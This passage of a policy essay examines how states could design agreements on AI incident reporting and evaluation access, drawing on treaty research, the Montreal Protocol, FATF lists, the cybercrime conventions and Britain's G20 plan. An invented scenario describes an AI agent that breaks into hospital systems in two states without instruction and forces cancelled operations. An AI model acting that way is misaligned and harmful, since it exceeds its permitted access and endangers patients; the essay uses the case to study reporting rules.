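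Gilligan also assumes that each state's preferred policy for itself doesn't depend on what the others do. This is doubtful for states competing over AI. The US might accept a month's delay for foreign testing only if Chinese developers had to accept it too. A lighter duty for China would then make the US less willing, and the trade-off would return. The problem is greater for evaluation access, which can delay a release, than for incident reporting, which takes less of a developer's time.

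Some tasks need one rule for everyone. Gilligan's example is the euro, since countries that share a currency must share a monetary policy. In an AI agreement, the definition of an incident and the reporting form must also be the same for everyone. Other duties can differ between states. The United States could report what its developers discover, Australia could report harm on its own territory, and only states with frontier developers would need to provide access to them.

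Researchers have tested the trade-off between depth and participation in several ways, with mixed results. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, consider the usual claim too simple because depth has several dimensions, including how specific the obligations are. Among regional economic organisations, the number of members does not predict how deeply experts think the members cooperate. An agreement can also look deeper than it is. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* notes that what members of the world trade system do may differ greatly from what they agree to do.

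Chacha and Nussipov argue in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements* that when a large group writes its first agreement, it has to trade depth of commitment for breadth of membership, because its members want different things. They expect this trade-off to disappear in follow-up agreements. Governments are only now writing their first agreements on AI incidents and testing, so they should take the trade-off seriously even if it weakens later.

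*Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, by Thompson and Verdier, describes the drawbacks of both a single treaty and separate bilateral agreements. A single treaty wastes incentives by offering every state the same deal, however burdensome compliance would be for that state. Bilateral agreements let each pair of states choose its own terms, but connecting every pair among ten states would take 45 agreements. A common text with different duties for different members would avoid much of both problems.

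### Two illustrations: public goods and club goods

A state's decision to join also depends on whether outsiders get the benefits anyway. The following two models are illustrations with invented numbers.

In the first model, the agreement produces a public good, meaning a benefit that members can't keep from others. Each member bears a cost *c* and gives a benefit *b* to every state, including itself. With *k* members, each gets *kb − c*, and each outsider gets *kb*. In the second model, the agreement produces a club good, which only members receive. Each member bears a cost *c* and receives reports worth *v* from every other member. With *k* members, each gets *(k − 1)v − c*, and outsiders get nothing.

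The table uses *b* = 1, *v* = 1 and *c* = 3.5.

| Number of members | Public good: each member | Public good: each outsider | Club good: each member | Club good: each outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.5 | 3 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 10 | 5.5 | 0 |

With the public good, a group of four is stable. If one member left, the other three would each lose 0.5 by continuing, so they would stop, and the state that left would get nothing. But a fifth state gets 4 by staying out and only 1.5 by joining, so it stays out. In a world of ten states, the group of four produces a total gain of 26. If all ten took part, the total would be 65, but each would be tempted to leave.

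This result is less bleak if states can start with modest promises. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* describes a model in which members cooperate only partly, and a small initial group can become large over time. However, these broad agreements are shallower and don't last as long as narrow ones.

By contrast, the club is hard to start. With only four members, each would lose by taking part, so no state wants to found it alone. Once there are five, each member gains, and any state outside would gain by joining. Members also benefit from each newcomer's reports, so they have a reason to refuse a state only if admitting it would harm them more than its reports would help, for instance because it might leak the members' reports.

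The technical details of incident reports fit the club model well. A state can restrict them to governments that have promised to protect them, which gives other governments that want to see them a reason to join. But if a report leads a developer to repair its model, everyone who uses the model benefits, including people in countries that never joined. Members would also be wrong to withhold an urgent warning from a non-member whose hospitals were in danger. Incident reporting therefore has some features of a public good, although membership still brings a private benefit.

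The safety gained from evaluations is closer to the public good. If Britain's AI Security Institute finds a dangerous ability and the developer fixes it before release, users everywhere are safer, whether or not their governments paid for the test. The model would predict few testers and many beneficiaries, which is roughly what has happened. It would not predict that Britain would fund so much testing largely by itself, but Britain presumably also gets benefits that others don't, such as expertise and early knowledge of weaknesses in its own systems. An agreement could offer similar benefits by reserving detailed results and test logs for states that contribute money, staff or access to models.

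Safety also depends on which states take part. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, which concerns companies that make DNA to order, warns that unregulated providers anywhere can become safe havens. Similarly, a developer in a country with no testing rules could publish the weights of a dangerous model, which people in any country could then use. An agreement that did not include the developer's home state could not prevent this.

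The club model has a related weakness, because it treats every member's reports as equally valuable. Suppose nine states have no frontier developers, and each one's reports are worth 0.2 to every other member. If they form a club at the same cost of 3.5 per member, each gets reports worth 1.6 and loses 1.9 overall. If a state with several frontier developers then joins, and its reports are worth 5 to each of the others, the nine gain 3.1 each, but the new member receives reports worth only 1.8 and loses 1.7.

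The nine could still persuade the frontier state to join by each giving it something worth 0.2. It would then gain slightly, and they would keep most of their benefit. In practice, they could offer information about harms that its developers can't see, help with testing, or easier access to their markets. A frontier state might have no reason to join on the same terms as everyone else.

### What studies of past treaties found

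The largest review of treaty effects somewhat supports agreements among small groups and casts doubt on agreements without enforcement. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) screened 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties. They converted the results of the 82 studies that reported enough detail to a common statistical scale and combined them. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had the intended effects, but the team found no significant effect in the intended direction for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian law, shipping or security.

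Mathieu Poirier, one of the researchers, told Nautilus in *Do International Treaties Work?* that smaller negotiations, those among roughly fewer than five countries, were associated with greater effects. He suggested that members of such groups may already agree or may feel more accountable to one another. The research protocol, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, included the number of parties among its topics, so the comparison was planned in advance. But states that form a small group may have been about to change their policies anyway, which would make their treaty look more effective than it was. The review covered only treaties among more than two countries, as Poirier and Hoffman explain in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, so it provides no evidence about bilateral agreements.

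*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Global Strategy Lab's summary of its own research, reports that enforcement was the only design feature studied that was associated with better results outside trade and finance. Enforcement means real consequences, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency showed no such association. The summary concludes that future treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort unless they include enforcement.

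That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The analysis covered 53 treaties, according to Poirier, while York University's *Do international treaties actually work?* (2022) mentions more than 250,000 in existence. Researchers study the treaties for which they have data, and these may not be typical. States also don't join treaties or add penalties at random, so a group that accepts penalties may have been more serious from the beginning.

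The Convention on the Rights of the Child shows how hard the results can be to interpret. Poirier said the convention was associated with worse human rights practices and more child labour. But almost every country joined within a few years, so researchers had very few non-members for comparison. Better reporting of abuses could also make a country's record look worse. A treaty used mainly to send warnings may need a different test, such as how often warnings arrived in time to be useful.

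The timing of the effects is also surprising. Hoffman, writing for Democracy Without Borders, reports that studies of the period after ratification found much smaller effects, and studies of the period after entry into force found none. Poirier thinks the negotiations may cause much of the effect, because they bring officials together and attract public attention. Alternatively, governments may change their policies before they ratify, so a study that starts later misses the change. If either explanation is right, negotiations on AI could be useful well before a treaty takes effect, but governments should not expect a signed text to keep changing behaviour by itself.

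In 2010, WHO's members adopted a voluntary code to limit the harm that rich countries do when they recruit health workers from poorer ones. In *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment*, researchers asked well-placed people in four high-income countries about the code's effects after 11 months and again after four years. Both times, most said that it had led to no significant change in policy. The Paris Declaration on AI is also voluntary, so its signatories should check fairly soon whether it has changed what anyone does.

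The political scientist Barbara Koremenos studied what agreements contain. She drew 234 at random from the United Nations' treaty collection, covering economics, the environment, human rights and security, so her sample is not limited to famous treaties. About half had provisions for settling disputes, so states evidently don't consider them necessary for every task. These provisions were more common when members had a strong temptation to cheat or faced an uncertain future. An agreement to exchange contact details has little need for them. Evaluation access is more likely to need them, or at least some other consequence for refusal, because a home state may be tempted to refuse access just when its newest model is most valuable.

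A state can also escape a promise legally by withdrawing. Koremenos and Allison Nau compared the notice periods for leaving 86 agreements. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) uses their data to place a four-month notice period at the 28th percentile, so most of the agreements require longer notice. It recommends four months for a treaty limiting the computing power used to train AI, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long. For evaluation access, four months would be too short if a developer could postpone a release until its government had left. The agreement could prevent this by keeping the access duty in force for any model whose training began before the withdrawal.

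Finke expects states to comply with such a treaty mainly to protect their reputations, since they would have little material power over one another. That may be realistic between great powers, but in aviation, finance and the protection of the ozone layer, states have added practical consequences for noncompliance.

### Trade limits, audits and lists

The Montreal Protocol gave states a reason to join by restricting trade with non-members. It controls chemicals that damage the ozone layer, including the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Members could not import CFCs from non-members from 1990, or export CFCs to them from 1993. Members also restricted imports of products containing CFCs from non-members. Protecting the ozone layer is a public good, but these rules added a club good, trade with the members.

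The threat was credible because the members made up most of the market. Gilligan notes that when the protocol took effect in 1989, its members, 29 states and the European Community, accounted for 82% of world CFC consumption. South Korea, whose car and electronics industries used CFCs, joined in 1992. By 2009 every UN member had joined.

Trade limits were one reason among several. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply, and a fund set up in 1990 helped pay their costs. Chemical companies were also developing substitutes. The protocol attracted reluctant states partly by giving them lighter duties, so it supports Gilligan's argument as well as the case for trade limits. It also allowed members to trade with a non-member that could show it met the same limits. A similar rule would be useful for AI, because members could reward a developer's good conduct even if its government refused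 to sign.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which also sets the rules for accident investigations, has audited its members since 1999 to check whether their aviation authorities can license pilots, inspect airlines and fix problems. In 2015 its auditors found serious weaknesses in Thailand's authority, and ICAO published a warning. ICAO had no power to ground aircraft, but Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines, and the US lowered Thailand's safety rating. Thailand strengthened its oversight, and ICAO withdrew the warning in October 2017.

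The Thai case may help explain why Hoffman and colleagues found no benefit from transparency alone. The audit gave useful information to governments that already had the power to refuse flights. In an AI agreement, auditors could check whether a member had a reporting law, an office that answered urgent messages and a laboratory able to contain a dangerous model. If a member failed the audit, the others could stop sending it technical details until it fixed the problem. Such an audit would not reveal whether a company had hidden a particular incident, just as ICAO's auditors don't inspect every flight.

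A group of states can influence countries that never joined it by publishing a list of those that don't cooperate. The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it now has 40 members. Its recommendations are not legally binding. In 2000 and 2001, FATF listed 23 non-member countries and territories as uncooperative. By October 2006 it had removed all of them from the list, after they changed their laws or practices. It still publishes a list of places under increased monitoring and a shorter list of high-risk ones.

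The lists matter because banks may charge more for business with a listed country or avoid the country altogether. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listing made governments quicker to outlaw the financing of terrorism. In a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that countries on the monitoring list lost capital inflows worth 7.6% of GDP on average.

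There is better evidence that pressure from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) changes laws than that it reduces crime, because money laundering is hard to measure. The pressure also varies with a country's power. FATF's reviewers found serious gaps in American rules on company ownership in 2016, but FATF has never put the United States on a list. An AI group that copied this method might change the laws of small states that matter little to AI development without affecting the home states of frontier developers.

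### An agreement without the United States or China

These methods become much weaker if both the United States and China stay out. The Montreal members controlled a market that outsiders needed, but members of an AI agreement without either country would mostly be customers of companies outside it. If they banned American models, their own hospitals and businesses would suffer immediately. The US government has also shown that it will sometimes cut off foreigners itself.

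The European Union's market is large enough to put pressure on foreign companies, but their governments can resist. In 2012 the EU began charging airlines for emissions from flights into and out of Europe. China told its airlines not to take part without permission, and the US Congress passed a law that let the government forbid American airlines to comply. That November, the European Commission proposed suspending the charge for those flights, and EU governments agreed the following year. A rule requiring AI developers to give foreign institutes access to unreleased models could meet the same resistance.

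Members would probably do better to start with their own purchases. Ministries and public hospitals could buy only from developers that promised in their contracts to report incidents directly and give testers access to models already on sale. Like the Montreal exemption, this would judge the company on what it did, regardless of what its government had signed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft might accept, since they have already endorsed the Paris Declaration without the US government. Washington could still intervene, as it did when it asked companies to withhold new models from Britain, but it would have less reason to object to reports of harm in the buyer's own country than to foreign tests before release.

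The group could also publish a list of developers that reported late or refused access to testers. The list would matter only if buyers or insurers acted on it, as banks do with FATF's lists. If all the leading developers were on it and ministries kept buying from them because they had no alternative, the companies could ignore it. The members should therefore agree on what they would stop buying before they publish any names.

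A major state's absence may also affect whether others join. *Latent influence networks in global environmental politics* models how American ratification of the climate convention affected other states' choices. Ratification changed the estimated probability that Mexico and Russia, for example, would join a separate treaty on desertification. Not all the effects were positive, so American membership doesn't always attract other states. But the results suggest that an agreement without the United States could lack other members as well as American reports.

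Waiting for both the United States and China to join could be worse than starting without them. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, can take effect only when 44 named states have ratified it. Nine of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it or have withdrawn their ratification. The treaty's monitoring network operates anyway and has detected North Korean nuclear tests. States could likewise start exchanging AI incident reports without waiting for either country.

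The club model suggests that nine states with reports worth 0.2 to one another would gain from membership if its burden on each were less than 1.6. This is a reason to begin with something that requires little work, such as a common form and a list of officials to contact, and to add audits or secure data systems later. The reports would cover harm on members' own territory and would often lack the developer's logs, but several governments might recognise the same fault sooner by comparing reports.

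China's absence from an evaluation agreement would matter less than America's, at least once models have been released. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so members could test those models without permission from the company or its government. The leading American models are mostly closed, so members would need the developer's help to test them. But a developer can't recall weights after publishing them, so tests of published Chinese models would warn members too late to prevent the release.

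## Adding members and keeping separate agreements compatible

A small group of states that begins with a common reporting form and a list of contacts will leave out most of the countries an AI incident could affect. Whether it can add them later depends largely on the accession clause, which its founders write before they know who will apply.

### Who can keep a new member out

Under the simplest rule, open accession, any state can join by depositing a document, and no existing member can refuse it. The 1986 nuclear notification convention works this way. Other agreements let members decide whom to admit. The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, opened in Budapest in 2001 to help police get electronic evidence from abroad, admits countries outside the Council by invitation. The Council of Europe's *Benefits of acceding* sets out the procedure. A government shows, with a law or a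 draft law, that it can carry out the convention, and writes to the Council's secretary general. If the current parties agree, the government receives an invitation and completes its own ratification.

The existing parties must agree unanimously to invite a new country, so each country that joins gains a veto over later applicants. Joining can also take years after the parties have agreed. Kazakhstan received its invitation in April 2023, according to Vremya's *По цифровому следу* (2026), and handed over its ratification papers three and a half years later, in October 2026, according to Lifenews' *Казахстан укрепляет международное сотрудничество* (2026).

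A technical entry condition makes admission less political. The OECD's chemical testing system, for example, fully admits countries outside the OECD whose laboratory monitoring passes an evaluation. An AI reporting agreement could admit any state that had a reporting law and a contact point that answered a test message at night. Members could still vote against an applicant, but they would have to explain which condition it had failed.

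States waiting to join can usually attend as observers, so their officials can learn the work before they have duties. Observer status for companies, researchers and campaign groups is more disputed. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) reports that governments failed in January 2026 to agree on rules for such groups at meetings of the UN cybercrime convention. They disagreed about how long accreditation should last, when observers could speak and whether they could mention particular countries. Excluding these groups would harm an AI agreement more than the cybercrime convention, since AI developers and independent testers have much of the evidence.

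A wider treaty can also take over a small agreement's text, usually as a protocol. The clearest precedents are in trade. In 1979 a minority of the members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade signed separate codes on subjects such as technical standards and subsidies. When governments created the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 1995, they made most of these codes binding on every member, so a country that had declined them could avoid them only by staying out of the WTO. Adding a group's agreement to the WTO's rulebook is now much harder because it requires consensus. In 2024 India and South Africa blocked an agreement on investment that more than 120 members supported.

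| Step | Who can block it |
|---|---|
| Open accession | Nobody |
| Invited accession, as at Budapest | Any existing party |
| Entry by technical evaluation | The members that judge the evaluation |
| Observer status | Any member, if the meeting decides by consensus |
| Amendment of the Budapest text | Any party, because all must accept it |
| Absorption into a wider treaty | Any member of that treaty under a consensus rule, or just over a third of those voting under a two-thirds rule |

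Founders who hope the UN will adopt their clause should first look at the UN's voting rule. They should also keep their own agreement in force until every member has ratified the new protocol. Otherwise, a state that is slow to ratify would stop receiving warnings.

### The two cybercrime treaties

States have tried to address cybercrime through both a regional convention opened to other countries and a UN treaty. The Council of Europe's members wrote the Budapest Convention with a few outside countries, including the United States, Canada and Japan. Russia, then a member of the Council of Europe, never signed it and campaigned for a UN treaty. EU Cyber Direct reports that China consistently supported that campaign. The General Assembly created a negotiating committee in December 2019 and adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime five years later.

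Russia's proposals for the UN treaty included offences such as extremism and "discrediting the authorities", according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*, but the adopted text covers hacking and fraud. Russia now plans to ratify the treaty, which it initiated, with reservations.

| | Budapest Convention | UN Convention against Cybercrime |
|---|---|---|
| Drafters | Council of Europe members and a few invited states | More than 150 countries |
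| Who may join | Invited states | Any state |
| Members | 82 parties in June 2026, before Kazakhstan's ratification | 96 signatories and 3 ratifications by 4 December 2026 |
| Ratifications needed to take effect | 5 | 40 |
| Contact points | Each party names one that is available 24 hours a day | The same duty, and states may use existing networks |
| Safeguards | National law must protect human rights and keep investigative powers proportionate | Similar duties, plus a clause against using the convention to suppress human rights |
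| United States | Party | Has not signed |
| China | Neither party nor observer | Has signed |

The figures for the UN convention come from Propp (2026), *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, and those for Budapest from the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). Three states have ratified the UN text, Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam, all between February and April 2026 (Dutch Treaty Database, *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*). Kazakhstan's parliament has also approved ratification (Qazinform, *Kazakhstan to join international cooperation in combating cybercrime*), so a state evidently can belong to both systems. The 40 ratifications almost certainly won't arrive before signing closes on 31 December, although Carl Thayer, an academic in Australia, said earlier in the year that they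 might (VietnamPlus, *Hanoi Convention puts Vietnam at forefront of cybercrime fight*, 2026).

However, three ratifications in 13 months is not unusually slow. The Budapest Convention had two after the same period. It took effect in 2004 because it needed only five ratifications; if it had needed 40, it would not have taken effect until about 2013. States that want AI incident reports soon should set a low ratification threshold and let others join when they are ready.

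#### How Budapest grew

The Budapest Convention's membership outside Europe grew slowly at first. Australia, which had not helped write the text, joined at the end of 2012, 11 years after the signing. Membership then grew faster while governments were negotiating and finishing the UN cybercrime treaty. Fourteen countries joined between December 2023 and May 2026, including Cameroon, Ecuador, Fiji, Rwanda and New Zealand.

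Practical help probably contributed. The Council of Europe runs an office in Romania that helps countries worldwide build their capacity to apply the convention. A Council of Europe leaflet notes that any country can also use the convention as a model law without joining. CADE's *Council of Europe report shows near-global adoption of cybercrime laws* says that by the end of 2025, 54% of states had specific powers for securing electronic evidence broadly in place. Half of the UN's members were parties to the convention, had signed it or had been invited to join. The text has therefore influenced countries that may never join, though the figures can't show how many would have passed similar laws anyway.

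#### The objection to other people's texts

Brazil at first declined to join the Budapest Convention. According to EU Cyber Direct, it argued that the treaty was biased towards the West and that Brazil had taken no part in drafting it. The objection delayed Brazil, but the country began the accession process in December 2019 and joined three years later.

Russia belonged to the Council of Europe while the organisation was writing the convention, so its refusal had other causes. It objected mainly to a clause that lets investigators obtain data stored in another country with the consent of someone entitled to disclose it, without asking that country's government. Taking part in the negotiations doesn't settle a disagreement of that kind. Founders of an AI agreement should try to find out why a state objects, since wider consultation may persuade a state like Brazil but would do little to persuade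 one like Russia.

States that join the Budapest Convention late can't change the original articles without every party's consent, but they help issue guidance and prepare new protocols through the committee of parties. An AI agreement could go further by setting a date to review the whole text, with newcomers voting on the same terms as founders.

#### Similar safeguards, different members

The two treaties have similar written safeguards, and the UN's are in some respects stronger. In the final negotiations, Iran tried to remove the clause against suppressing human rights but lost the vote 102 to 23. But both treaties rely on national law to supervise the police, and national courts vary. The Council of Europe's own members also answer to the European Court of Human Rights, while the UN convention has no comparable court. A confidentiality clause in an AI agreement raises the same problem,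 because two states could accept identical wording but give very different protection to a report about an unrepaired weakness.

States that have joined the global text also have different duties under it. All three ratifying states have opted out of the procedure that could take disputes to the International Court of Justice. Qatar has also rejected the articles on child sexual abuse material, the grooming of children and the sharing of intimate images without consent, citing Islamic law and its own legislation. Azerbaijan will treat interference with data as a crime only if it causes serious harm. A comprehensive AI treaty could restrict such reservations, but some states would then refuse to join.

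#### Adding protocols

Both treaties have had trouble with protocols. The Budapest Convention's second protocol, on faster disclosure of electronic evidence, opened for signature in May 2022. By December 2025, 52 states had signed it and two had ratified it, so adding a module to an established agreement can be as slow as starting a global treaty. But CADE reports that between 30 and 40 countries have been changing their laws to match the protocol, which suggests a text can be useful before it takes effect.

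UN members will meet in January 2027 to consider a protocol to a convention that isn't yet in force. The convention's terms don't allow them to adopt a protocol until the convention has 60 parties. Several proposals concern AI. China wants to criminalise the deliberate spreading of false information with AI, and Russia's much broader draft covers the criminal use of AI alongside extremism and offences involving historical content. Anjum and Abdalla object that the convention is already technology-neutral, so using AI doesn't by itself turn an act into a new crime. The European Union, Norway and New Zealand have also urged restraint. Britain's test is the most useful for AI negotiators. Before adding a module, they could ask whether the existing agreement is insufficient and whether other agreements leave a real gap.

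### The argument over fragmentation

Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp set out the general arguments in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), some years before Maas helped write the proposal for a framework convention. They argue that a central body would have more political influence and be cheaper to take part in, which matters to governments that can't send experts to many separate meetings. It could also discourage forum shopping, in which governments take a question to whichever body is likely to give the answer they want. Cihon, Maas and Kemp think forum shopping can sometimes be useful, though, because it lets states leave a body that has stopped working. Central bodies can also be slow to create and hard to change, and strict rules may keep states from joining. They conclude that a badly designed central institution could be worse than fragmentation,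 and recommend watching whether separate institutions learn to coordinate.

In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick largely assume that AI will be governed by a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with none in charge. Different groups could work on different tasks and make progress without waiting for a treaty. Klein and Patrick also foresee gaps, duplicated work and more forum shopping, and they want countries to limit these problems by agreeing on shared principles at the start. They treat cyberspace as a warning of what happens when the major powers disagree.

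The cybercrime treaties partly support that warning. The United States belongs only to the Budapest Convention and Vietnam has ratified only the UN convention, so neither treaty connects investigators in the two countries. The overlap should cause fewer problems for the many states that have signed both, because both treaties use 24-hour contact points and a state can name the same office for both.

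#### One incident under three agreements

Small differences between agreements matter more for incident reports than for police requests, as an invented example shows. State A is home to a frontier developer and belongs to three agreements. Its two-state agreement with State B covers near misses and gives A 48 hours to report. Its agreement with State D covers uninstructed actions by AI agents and requires notice within 24 hours of establishing that nobody instructed the agent. A regional agreement that includes State C covers only confirmed serious harm and allows ten days.

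On Monday at 9am, A's authority learns from the developer that an agent has broken into hospital record systems in B and C. Investigators at first suspect that an attacker planted hidden instructions. On Wednesday at noon, they establish from the logs that nobody did. On Friday at noon, a hospital in B confirms that the intrusion forced it to cancel urgent operations and that patients suffered serious harm.

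| Agreement | When the deadline starts to run | Notice due | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, near misses | Monday, 9am | Wednesday, 9am | B |
| A and D, uninstructed actions | Wednesday, noon | Thursday, noon | D |
| Regional, confirmed harm | Friday, noon | Monday, noon, two weeks after the discovery | C and the other regional members |

A's officials have to write three reports, which is a nuisance but not a serious objection to separate agreements. The more serious problem is that A can lawfully wait two weeks before telling C, even though the agent also reached one of C's hospitals. B has known since Wednesday, but its agreement forbids it to share the report without A's consent. D, where nothing happened, hears about the incident 11 days before C does. A could warn C voluntarily, and a sensible government would, but the agreements are meant for cases in which a government does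 not want to give a warning.

A single treaty would fix this only if it used the near-miss definition. If its negotiators had chosen the confirmed-harm definition to attract more members, B would have waited as long as C. The definition therefore matters more than the number of agreements, although a single treaty would apply the same definition to every member.

Separate agreements could avoid most of the trouble with a few model clauses:

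- A report prepared for one agreement satisfies the others if it arrives by the earliest deadline.
- Any recipient may pass on a bare warning, with the model, the type of system affected and an official to call, but without the technical details.
- The first authority to report an incident gives it a reference number, so that annual totals don't count it three times.

Nuclear regulators manage a similar overlap. EU members report radiological emergencies both to the IAEA and through a European system dating from 1987, and the two organisations have developed a common data format so that a government can send the same information to both. AI agreements could also use a common format while keeping their separate memberships, but this wouldn't help C unless they also included the forwarding clause.

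### States without an AI security institute

Most countries resemble C more than A or B. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the rules of 19 countries and the European Union, none of which hosts a frontier developer by the paper's definition. It covered four areas: assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, banning certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three areas, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction had imposed a binding duty on model developers to have their models evaluated. Almost every evaluation body in the sample lacked the power to act on its findings.

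The paper is a working draft with data up to 30 July 2026, and it counts provisions without measuring how well they work. Still, the count shows that international agreements will often have little domestic law to connect to. Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can close many of these gaps themselves before agreeing internationally on which capabilities to prohibit. This is plainly right for incident reporting, since a government can require reports of harm on its own territory without anyone's permission. It is less helpful for evaluation, because a country can require tests of foreign models by law and still have nobody able to run them.

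What such a country receives depends on the form of the agreement.

| Form | Incident warnings | Test results | Influence over the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global treaty with a reporting duty | A right to them once it joins | Whatever the treaty's own body shares | A vote from the beginning |
| Small agreement with invited accession | Only after the members admit it | Detailed results as a member, goodwill as an outsider | None over the original text, some over later ones |
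| Non-binding register and repository | Brief notices, if others choose to send them | Published findings that are not sensitive | Little, unless it was one of the founders |

A small agreement offers its members the most detailed test results. The global treaty looks better for warnings and influence, but only if home states such as the United States join and comply. The cybercrime agreements also give some reason for caution about legal promises of help. The UN convention has a chapter on technical assistance to developing countries, as La Prensa's *Convención de las NN.UU contra el Ciberdelito* notes, but the Budapest office was training officials long before that convention existed. A poorer country gets more from a small agreement with a staffed training office than from an unfunded right to assistance.

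Goodwill is a weak basis for sharing test results. The UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* reports that governments at the first AI safety summit, in 2023, expressed an ambition to share evaluation results with other countries "where relevant", which lets the government holding the results decide what is relevant. A standard clause could instead require an institute to warn every state when it finds a severe danger in a released AI model.

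Warnings don't address the complaint about who writes the rules. Schwab and colleagues point out that no state from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia helped negotiate the Council of Europe's AI convention. Cameroon and Ghana became observers on the organisation's AI committee only in 2025, after the convention had opened for signature. Yet Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in the paper's sample. Founders who leave such countries out invite Brazil's old objection and lose drafters with relevant experience. Inviting two or three of them to write the first reporting clause would be easy, because that text requires no access to secret models.

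### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain hopes to bring many of these states together through the G20, a forum of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union, which it will lead in 2027. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the UN in September 2026 that he wanted "a single set of global principles and standards", according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027* (2026). On 30 November he called the intended result a "Manchester Compact". It would be agreed at a summit on 27–28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026).

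10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails. Humans should be able to notice when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI serves good purposes. Britain also offers other countries the expertise of its AI Security Institute, which will publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. A government without testers may find the institute's help more useful than the compact, though Britain has not said how many countries the institute could help or what it would share with them.

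The G20 has extended smaller groups' work to more countries before. In 2009 its leaders turned a financial stability forum founded by the G7 into a board that included all the G20 countries. In 2019 they endorsed AI principles drawn from the OECD's, adding the support of China, India and Russia, which are not OECD members. Those principles set no reporting deadline and gave foreign testers no access, and their lack of detail probably made them easier to endorse.

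The G20 works by consensus, so any member can block the compact or insist on vaguer wording. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, citing Politico, says the plan needs American and Chinese approval and that few people know what form it will take. An unnamed senior figure familiar with the British discussions described the approach as almost a coalition of the willing. Such a coalition differs from a single global set of standards, and Britain will need to choose between them if Washington refuses.

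It could prepare for both by splitting the text in two. All G20 members might accept general principles and a common incident form, while a detailed annex on deadlines, contact points and tests would apply only to governments that signed it. If the annex were open to any state with a reporting law and a working contact point, a country outside the G20 could join without an invitation, and no G20 member could veto its entry.
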